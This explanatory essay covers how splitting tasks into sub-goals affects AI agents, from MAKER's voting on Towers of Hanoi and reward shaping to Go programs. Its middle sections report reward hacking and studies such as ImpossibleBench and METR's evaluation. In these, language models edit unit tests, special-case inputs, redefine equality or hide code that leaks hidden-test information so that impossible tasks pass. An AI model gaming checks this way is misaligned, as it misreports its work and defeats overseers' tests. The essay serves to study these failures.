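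MAKER splits the task into single moves and makes a fresh call to the model for each one. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No call includes the long record of earlier moves that tends to make a language model less reliable.

MAKER doesn't test whether a move is right. Instead it takes a vote. It asks the model for the same move again and again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and suppose, as the worst case, that all its wrong answers agree with one another. If *p* is more than one half, the chance of getting all *s* moves right is:

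$$\left( \frac{1}{1 + \left( \frac{1-p}{p} \right)^k} \right)^{s}$$

A model that is right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle if it answers only once per move. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with an error rate of roughly one in a thousand, and the system got every move right.

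Voting is affordable only because each call produces so few moves. If each call had to produce a hundred moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all hundred matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if a model is right 99% of the time per move, the whole task costs about 2.7 times as much with a hundred moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with a thousand. By contrast, the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the total number of moves.

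The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. MAKER needed 18 votes for move 10,241. Two of the competing answers treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one, so asking again often produced the same kind of mistake. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) were wrong about 10% of the time.

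This is also the main difference between a vote and a test. A vote accepts a wrong move that the model makes consistently, which a perfect test would reject. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a similar distinction. It presents MAKER as an example of how splitting and cross-checking can keep errors near zero, but MAKER matches the paper's theory only in structure, because the theory covers definite checks and MAKER relies on repeated sampling.

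The most serious objection to the experiment is that the designers supplied the strategy. The prompt for every call instructed the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. These two rules determine every move, so the model did not have to search for a strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They wanted to measure execution separately from insight, meaning the ability to work out a strategy.

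Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory led the work, concluded that splitting a problem into atomic steps makes reliability scale in a way that larger models alone cannot. The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion for tasks where someone already knows the steps and the model usually gets each one right. It supports Simon's argument about keeping finished work, but not Korf's about search. A preliminary multiplication experiment comes closer to the harder problem of finding the steps, because the model also proposed ways to split each problem and voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This result is encouraging, although people have known how to break up long multiplication for centuries.

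### Faster learning and longer routes

A learning agent saves work in a different way. When it is rewarded for reaching sub-goals, it learns sooner which states are worth reaching. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, measured this saving with value iteration, a method that estimates how much reward lies ahead from each state. Each round updates every state's estimate from those of its neighbours, so information about a reward spreads back one step per round.

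In one example, an agent starts eight steps from the goal in a small grid with walls. If only the goal carries a reward, the estimate for the starting square stays at zero until the eighth round, so until then the agent has no reason to choose one direction over another. Adding rewards at two sub-goals splits the route into legs of at most three steps. The method works on all the legs at the same time, so three rounds are enough.

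With *k* evenly spaced sub-goals, the number of rounds of value iteration falls from *d* to *d*/*k*. This saving is far smaller than Korf's exponential one, because value iteration already avoids examining the same state repeatedly. Agents that learn from their own attempts can gain more. In a maze with locked doors, Zhai and colleagues trained 100 agents with rewards for picking up keys and opening doors, and 100 with a reward only at the exit. After 40 practice runs, 90 agents in the first group could reach the exit, compared with three in the second. After 160 runs, all 100 in the first group and 74 in the second could reach it.

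The proof applies to one-way sub-goals, which the agent can reach only once in each run. Eating a food pellet in Pac-Man is one-way because the pellet is then gone, but surviving another move is not. In a small version of the game, agents rewarded for each pellet won 98% of their games after 2,500 practice runs. When Zhai and colleagues added an equal reward for surviving each move, the win rate was 13%. These agents focused on dodging the ghost and neglected the food, until the ghost caught them.

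Even one-way sub-goals can lead an agent to a worse route. In another maze, the shortest route out took 12 steps, but a longer one passed more doors. Agents earned 2 points for each key or door and 10 for the exit. After 3,150 practice runs, all 100 agents took 24 steps to reach the exit.

The agents were maximising their reward correctly. They valued a reward 10% less for each step they had to wait, so the 10 points at the exit were worth about 3.1 at the start of the short route and 0.9 at the start of the long one. Taking the long route therefore lost them about 2.2 points, but it earned them 12 points for keys and doors, compared with about 4 on the short one. When Zhai and colleagues raised the reward at the exit to 1,000, this loss grew to about 225 points, and the average route fell to 12.2 steps. The agents quickly learned to reach the exit, but needed much more training to find the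 shortest route. After 350 runs, all of them could reach the exit, but their average route was still 20.9 steps long.

A larger reward for the delivery wouldn't have made the courier take the shorter route. Its rewards don't shrink with time, so the increase would add the same amount to both routes. The two extra points for the key and the door would still outweigh the penalty for 12 extra moves, unless that penalty were more than about 0.17 points per move instead of 0.01.

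### The best route within a plan

Zhai and colleagues also proved that, if the final reward isn't too large compared with the others, the agent goes to the nearest sub-goal, then to the nearest one from there, and so on until it can reach the goal directly. Choosing the best next stage without considering the later ones is a general weakness of split tasks. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) gives the standard account of this weakness and distinguishes two criteria that a policy can meet.

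A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of any policy that respects the designer's division into sub-tasks. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each sub-task is the best for that sub-task alone, given the policies for any smaller sub-tasks inside it. In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a target in the next room. If "leave the room" is its own sub-task, the recursively optimal policy uses the nearer door, even when the other door makes the whole trip shorter.

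The courier can show both standards at once. Suppose a second key hangs a little further from the robot's starting point but much closer to the store-room:

| Standard | Route | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | Nearer key, door, desk | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Further key, door, desk | 12 + 4 + 10 = 26 |
| Best with no sub-goals imposed | Hatch, desk | 18 |

The robot takes four extra moves because it learned to fetch a key without considering what it needed the key for. It takes another eight because the designer's plan goes through the door. Better learning can remove the first four, but the other eight will remain as long as the robot has to follow the plan.

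Designers sometimes accept the first loss deliberately. A policy for "get the nearest key" doesn't depend on what the robot will do next, so the robot can learn it once and use it for every errand that needs a key. A policy that accounts for the rest of the errand may have to be different for each errand. As a compromise, Dietterich allowed the designer to give a sub-task extra rewards for ending in a convenient state, such as holding the key closer to the door. This recovers the four moves, but only if the designer already knows which end states are convenient.

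### Proving a step once

Reusing a result can save much more work than it adds. The clearest example is in mathematics, where someone who needs the same intermediate result several times proves it once, as a lemma, and then cites it. In *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) studied how much reusing lemmas helps a program that learns to find proofs.

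In their model, a student program learns by imitating the successful proofs of a teacher. At each point in a proof, the student ranks the possible next moves and tries only those on a shortlist. A separate program, the verifier, checks every move, so the student can't get away with a false proof but may fail to find a true one. For a flat student, which learns from proofs written out in full with no lemmas, the chance of success is at least:

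$$1 - L\,(\eta + c\,e^{p})$$

Here *L* is the average number of decisions in the teacher's proofs. *η* is the probability that the teacher's move falls outside its few most likely moves, so it measures how unpredictable good moves are. The student's error in imitating the teacher is *e*, and the constants *c* and *p* convert this error into a chance of leaving the teacher's move off the shortlist. The bracket is the risk at one decision, and the formula adds up that risk over the whole proof. If the risk is 1% per decision, a proof with 10 decisions succeeds at least 90% of the time, and one with 31 decisions at least 69% of the time.

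A hierarchical student first predicts an outline of the proof, in which several later steps can use the same lemma. It then proves each lemma once and stores it. The student's bound has separate terms for decisions about the outline and decisions inside the lemmas, minus a term for the chance that the predicted outline is wrong.

Sonoda and colleagues illustrate the difference with a statement *B* that takes seven steps to prove. The theorem is "(*B* and *B*) and (*B* and *B*)". A flat proof contains the seven steps four times, plus three steps that join the pieces, for a total of 31 decisions. A hierarchical proof needs seven decisions to prove *B* once and three to complete the parts of the outline, for a total of 10. If the theorem is repeatedly joined to a copy of itself until *B* appears 1,024 times, the flat proof takes 8,191 decisions and the hierarchical one takes 18. The flat count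 grows exponentially with the number of doublings, while the hierarchical count grows by one with each doubling.

More decisions mean that the student needs more example proofs to reach the same success rate. If the error *e* shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −*γ* as the number of examples *N* grows, and the two students learn at comparable rates, then, leaving aside constants and slower-growing factors:

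$$\frac{N_{\text{flat}}}{N_{\text{hier}}} \gtrsim \left( \frac{L_{\text{flat}}}{L_{\text{hier}}} \right)^{1/(p\gamma)}$$

If one proof is exponentially longer than another, it therefore also takes exponentially more examples to learn. With the learning rates that Sonoda and colleagues derive, the number of examples grows faster than the square of the proof's length, so even for the small proof, the version with 31 decisions needs more than nine times as many examples as the version with 10.

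However, the bounds show only that each *N* is a sufficient number of examples, not that it is the minimum. The guarantee for the flat student requires exponentially more examples, but the student itself might do well with far fewer. In particular, the model treats each copy of the proof of *B* as a new problem, even though the copies are identical. A student that recognised them as the same would lose much of its disadvantage, just as a search that recognises places it has already visited avoids much of the work in Korf's calculation. Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge this, and they make claims about actual minimums only for cases that meet additional assumptions.

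The gain also depends on repetition. The courier fetches one key, opens one door and delivers one parcel, so it has no sub-goal to solve once and reuse, and an outline would only add decisions. The few decisions in an outline may also be the hardest ones. Sonoda and colleagues note that *η* is large where a proof needs an inventive lemma, because many next steps then look equally plausible, even to the teacher. A student with 18 decisions to make can still fail if one of them is to think of the lemma.

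## When do passed tests fail to add up to the goal?

The verifier in Sonoda and colleagues' model never accepts a wrong step, and a proof made entirely of correct steps is correct. In most other tasks, an agent can pass a test without meeting the sub-goal, and it can meet a sub-goal in a way that damages the rest of the task.

### Stairs that spoil the house

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a house-building agent that assigns the stairs to a separate part of itself. If that part's only goal is good stairs, it could build an excellent staircase across the front door. Its goal should instead be stairs that suit the whole house. But if it has to weigh everything that makes a house good, the agent contains a second house-builder, and splitting the task has saved no work.

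The part therefore needs a sub-goal that is small enough to work on alone but still "points back" to the main goal. Demski and Garrabrant offer no general way to write one. An architect usually approximates one by requiring that the stairs fit a given shaft, carry a given load and leave certain doors clear. Each requirement reflects some of the house's purpose, and the method works as long as the architect has thought of the ways stairs can spoil a house.

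A complete list of sub-goals, in the KAOS sense, would include "the front door opens". Testing the door after the stairs are built would then reveal whether they block it. If the door was tested only before the stairs were built, every sub-goal can pass even though the house has no usable entrance. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which check after each change that everything that worked before still works.

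Making a sub-goal refer back to the overall goal is harder when the part pursuing it can influence its own assessment. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can tell a part to "do X" rather than "convince the wider system that I'm doing X" without passing on the whole goal. They think the problem may be manageable for parts that people design completely and for sub-goals that an agent sets explicitly. But designers eventually run out of ways to split the task and have to rely on trial and error, which can produce parts with aims of their own.

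### Collecting the same reward twice

The courier robot earned its point for the key only the first time it picked the key up. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a point every time the gripper closes on the key. If a dropped key stays within reach, the robot can open its gripper and close it again in two moves, which lose 0.02 points and earn 1. With a limit of 100 moves per run, it first picks up the key on move ten and has time for 45 more pickups, for a total of 46 − 1.00 = 45 points. Delivering the parcel by the planned route earns 2.70 points and ends the run, so the better the robot learns, the less likely it is to deliver the parcel.

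Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Randløv and Alstrøm described an early case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

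Klassen (2016) illustrates the mistake with a numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the last step, into the goal, gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.

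OpenAI reported a similar case in 2016 from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It scored more this way than it could by finishing the race. The points came from the game's own scoring, not from a bonus OpenAI had added. That score was a poor measure of racing, but it had probably worked well enough for human players, who mostly wanted to win.

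A milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once prevents loops. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route the agent prefers. The original courier's points for the key and the door had this effect.

### Rewards that cancel out

Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do it that leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its normal reward plus

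$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. The courier's rewards don't shrink with time, so *γ* is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential.

In a run of three steps, the extra rewards, discounted to the start, add up like this:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big)$$

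The first bracket adds *γ*Φ(*s*₁), and the second takes it away again. The same happens to *γ*²Φ(*s*₂). Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and for a run of *T* steps it leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions don't affect the starting state. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, the total shaping reward is always −Φ(*s*₀). Shaping then changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the policy that was best without it is still best. In tasks that never end, the last term shrinks to zero as long as *γ* is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

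In Klassen's example, the designer can raise the potential by 3 at each position along the row. The agent still earns 2 for a step forward, but it now loses 4 for a step back. If it goes forward and back, it loses 2 in total, the same as before the designer added anything.

For the courier, let the potential be 0 at the start, 1 when the robot holds the key, 2 once the door is open, and 0 when the run ends. Dropping the key now costs the point that picking it up earned. The two routes come out as follows:

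| | Key and door | Hatch |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | +1 | 0 |
| Opening the door | +1 | 0 |
| Passing the end test | +1 | +1 |
| Potential returning to 0 at the end | −2 | 0 |
| Cost of moves | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.82 |

These are the totals the robot would earn with the end test alone. It still gets a point after ten good moves, but the hatch is again the better route. Without the −2, the door route would go back to 2.70, so for the courier, taking the points back at the end is the entire fix.

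Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the rewards that doesn't have this form can make a worse policy look best. The exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

A potential can have sub-goals built into it. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is an estimate of the work left:

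$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here *n* is the number of sub-goals the agent has achieved, and *t* is the estimated number of steps it would need to reach the goal directly. If *t* is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The ideal potential would be each state's exact value under the best policy. That would make learning easy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

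### What potentials can't repair

The guarantee depends on how runs end. Suppose the designer stops every training run after 25 moves and forgets to reset the potential. A courier that gets the key, opens the door by move 20 and waits there finishes with 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 points, more than the 0.82 for delivering the parcel through the hatch. This can happen because the last state of a run with a time limit depends on the policy, so the leftover potential does too (*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, 2024).

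In 2017, Marek Grześ published a repair that sets the potential to zero whenever a run ends, including at a time limit. The waiting courier then earns −0.25, the same as one that spent 25 moves spinning on the spot. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that shaping then no longer creates differences between the totals of runs that miss the goal, so it doesn't help a learning method that compares only the totals of whole runs. The method in that paper keeps the potential at the end of a run, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

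Even with the repair, the guarantee covers only the best policy, and an agent may take a long time to find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes an agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway there, a good step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12. Stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because it ends the run and resets the potential from −0.5 to zero. Over a whole run, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so they differ only in the task's own reward. But an agent that has never reached the goal has only seen that stepping into lava is rewarded.

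*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can also give a positive shaping reward. However, no policy can raise its total by circling. With *γ* at 0.9 and a potential of −10 in every state of the loop, each step gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The discounted total is 10 whether the agent circles forever or leaves at once for a final state with zero potential.

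Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent learning values for its actions makes the same updates throughout, whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potential already added to its estimates. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and the agent can revise it with experience.

This makes potentials unusually robust to bad sub-goal tests. If the courier's gripper sensor registers a pencil as the key, the robot gains a point for grabbing the pencil and loses it by the end of the run. The robot may waste time on pencils during training, but its best policy stays the same.

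Shaping with potentials doesn't fix a fault in the end test, because it preserves the best policy for whatever that test rewards. If the scale in the desk registers a brick of the right weight, the robot can still earn the reward by delivering a brick. If the designer wants the lock to record who took the parcel, the goal itself has to include that record, since no potential will make the robot use the door. Potentials also don't help an agent that works through a checklist at run time, which needs to know whether each step really succeeded before it starts the next one.

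### A test that misses one failure in ten

In an earlier calculation, an agent had a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, with a perfect test after every step and one retry. Suppose the test now misses one failure in ten. The agent fails on 2% of attempts, so 0.2% of attempts end in an unnoticed error. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one such error is about 4%.

| Result of a 20-step run | No tests | Perfect tests | Tests that miss 1 failure in 10 |
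|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 67% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Stops at a known failure | 0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Finishes with an unnoticed error | 33% | 0% | 4.0% |

The leaky test is still worth having, since it cuts wrong results from 33% to 4%. However, with the test in place, most of the runs that go wrong look like successes. Unlimited retries would eliminate the known failures but leave the 4%, because the agent only retries what the test catches.

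On harder steps, retries can do harm. An agent that keeps trying until it passes will eventually pass, and the less often it succeeds honestly, the more of its passes will be false:

| Chance of getting the step right on each attempt | Share of passed results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 100% |

An agent that can't do the step at all passes the test after ten attempts on average. This is the mildest version of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. Demski and Garrabrant call this version "regressional". Selecting the highest scores also selects for errors in the measure, just as a basketball team chosen by height alone plays worse than its height suggests. A designer who knows the miss rate and the agent's success rate can correct for these errors, as the table does, but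 is unlikely to know the success rate on a step that no one has checked another way.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the test, but training on the test breaks this assumption. Suppose doing a step properly takes ten moves and earns a reward of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, while a trick that passes the test without doing the step properly takes two moves and earns 0.98. The agent may find the trick only once in 500 attempts at first, but training makes it more common because it earns more. By the time the agent uses it on 5% of steps, 64% of its 20-step runs contain an unnoticed error. If training continues until the agent finds the highest-reward policy, every run will contain one.

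Training removes the failures that the test catches, so the pass rate rises and a designer who watches only the test sees steady improvement. The miss rate the designer measured before training no longer applies, because it described an agent that wasn't looking for ways to pass. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of failure "extremal". In an extremal failure, a measure works over the range where people have tried it, but strong optimisation pushes the agent outside that range. They warn that the problem may not show up under weak optimisation.

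Some tricks work because the test checks for an effect of success that can also have other causes. The courier's door sensor normally reads "open" because the door is open, but a robot can get the same reading by holding a magnet against the sensor. In Demski and Garrabrant's example of this "causal" form, someone tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. More ordinary test runs wouldn't reveal the weakness, since the door and sensor agree in all of them, so the designer has to ask what else could produce the reading.

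### When only cheating passes

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models look for such tricks by giving them programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. It adapts tasks from two existing sets. LiveCodeBench asks for single functions, and SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software projects with many files. Each task comes with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

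Zhong and colleagues made two impossible versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written description, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions.

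GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off single-function tasks. Some of the 76% may be less dishonest than it seems, because a programmer who finds one test at odds with the description might reasonably guess that the test reflects what the client wants. That reasoning doesn't apply to the conflicting tasks, which no consistent program can pass.

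The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tests' exact inputs, counted calls so that the same input could give different answers, or changed what "equal" means. In one conflicting task, the tests required a value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counted as equal to any text. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used all four methods.

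All of these models are now more than a year old, so the rates matter less than what changed them:

- **Instructions.** On conflicting single-function tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On repair tasks, the strict instructions helped much less, reducing its rate from 66% to 54%.
- **Access.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped the editing, but not the other three methods.
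- **Retries.** Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.
- **A way out.** When a model could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting repair tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

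The effect of retries fits the table for hard steps. Retries help an agent that can do the work, but they also give an agent that can't more chances to pass. The way out works because it gives the agent an alternative to failing or cheating. The courier's extra sub-goal of checking the hook and calling for help if the key is missing also provides this alternative.

Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to read the transcripts and spot the cheating. They caught 86–89% of it on single functions but only 42–65% on repairs. In one case they accepted an explanation about "backward compatibility" for code that did the opposite of what the task required. A second test of this kind would help, but it would also miss some of the cheating.

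### Tests that reject good work

Test writers can create an impossible test by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that expert programmers had already screened for faulty tests. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set.

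In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

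Models sometimes passed such tests anyway, because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out. The model had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. All the models that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some tasks.

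OpenAI recommended a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete work through. Engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the set because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

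A test that rejects correct solutions wastes effort and can also teach an agent to cheat, because when honest solutions fail, only attempts that get around the test earn reward. Making a test that can be cheated stricter can therefore lead to more cheating if the new version also rejects some correct solutions.

### One model, three scores

The newest evidence comes from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

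| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. Counting cheating as failure is also flawed, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats.

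### From whole tasks to sub-goals

ImpossibleBench, the two audits and METR's evaluation all concern tests of whole tasks, so their rates can't simply be used in the 20-step calculation. A sub-goal test usually has less to check. Checking whether a gripper holds a key is easier than checking whether a repair to a large program is correct, so a designer may be able to write better tests for sub-goals than for the whole task.

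It is unclear whether agents cheat less on smaller tasks. GPT-5 cheated far less on single functions than on repairs, and the monitors caught more of the cheating on single functions. But the models had more tools for the repairs, and Zhong and colleagues found that more elaborate setups led to more cheating on repairs. Among the repair tasks, the models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut.

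The number of tests also matters. If 1% of sub-goal tests reject all correct work, 18% of 20-step tasks contain at least one such test, and the agent gets stuck there or cheats. Each test also gives the agent another chance to learn what the designer is checking. In some of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. An agent that writes its own sub-goal tests can just make them easy to pass.

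However, later steps can expose earlier mistakes. A courier that picks up a pencil instead of the key will pass a gripper test that doesn't check which object it holds, then fail at the door. If half of all unnoticed errors were caught this way, the 4% would fall to about 2%. The designer needs separate tests for the remaining errors, which no later step depends on, such as a missing entry in the lock's record.

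## What does an agent find when it searches for its own strategy?

A designer who scores only the end result needs just one good test and can't rule out a solution by choosing the wrong sub-goals. The best-known evidence of what an agent can do when it is free to find its own strategy comes from the board game Go. Go has an ideal end test, because the rules decide who has won and winning is all anyone wants from a Go program. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of Go programs, each starting with less human knowledge than the last.

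### Taking human knowledge out of Go

AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), began by learning to copy human players. One network trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, and learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, rewarded only for winning. A second network learned from these self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a search used both networks to look ahead.

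| Program | What people still supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, hand-written features of the board, the rules | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules and the board's symmetries | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | The rules | Won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, and also mastered chess and shogi |
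| MuZero (2020) | The legal moves in the current position, and who won | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, and about equal at chess and shogi |

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. DeepMind had also improved the networks and the search, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of removing human knowledge. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same kind of network and learning algorithm, but it started from human games and kept the hand-written features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training.

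DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network purely on human games. The copy was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard human corner sequences, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn in their first lessons. A designer writing sub-goals for learning Go would probably have put ladders near the top of the list.

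MuZero went further by searching with a model of the game that it had learned, so it did not use the game's rules while looking ahead.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. Commentators first thought it was a mistake, but the move turned out to be useful much later, and AlphaGo won the game.

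The search could find such a move because human habits only guided where it looked first. At each position, it explored the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is how well the move has turned out in the search so far, and *P*(*a*) is the network's estimate of the probability that an expert would play it. *N* is the total number of explorations from this position, *n*(*a*) is the number that explored this move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run a million times. An untried move with a *P* of 1 in 10,000 now gets a bonus of 0.1, while a favourite that the search has already explored 900,000 times gets less than 0.001. So the search will try the unlikely move unless it looks clearly worse. Once the search has tried the move, *Q* reflects how the move performed, and the move's bonus shrinks.

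This version of AlphaGo had learned from human games, so an agent can surprise people without starting from nothing, but it must be able to overrule its starting point. The courier can't overrule its reward for the key, because the key will still earn a point however much experience the courier has with the hatch. It could overrule a potential, which acts as a first guess that learning can revise.

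Professional players went on to study the programs' moves, and evidently learned good strategies that people had not discovered in centuries of play. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that professionals' decisions improved markedly and their moves became more original after such programs appeared.

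A strategy that an agent finds for itself can also fail in situations the agent has rarely tried. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost. Years later, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a strong program that also learned by self-play. Even amateurs could beat this opponent, but it steered KataGo into positions that had rarely come up when KataGo played itself.

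### The bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton draws a general conclusion from cases like these. He argues that researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that improve as computers get faster. He names two such methods, search and learning, and takes examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, a list of sub-goals is another way of building in what people already know.

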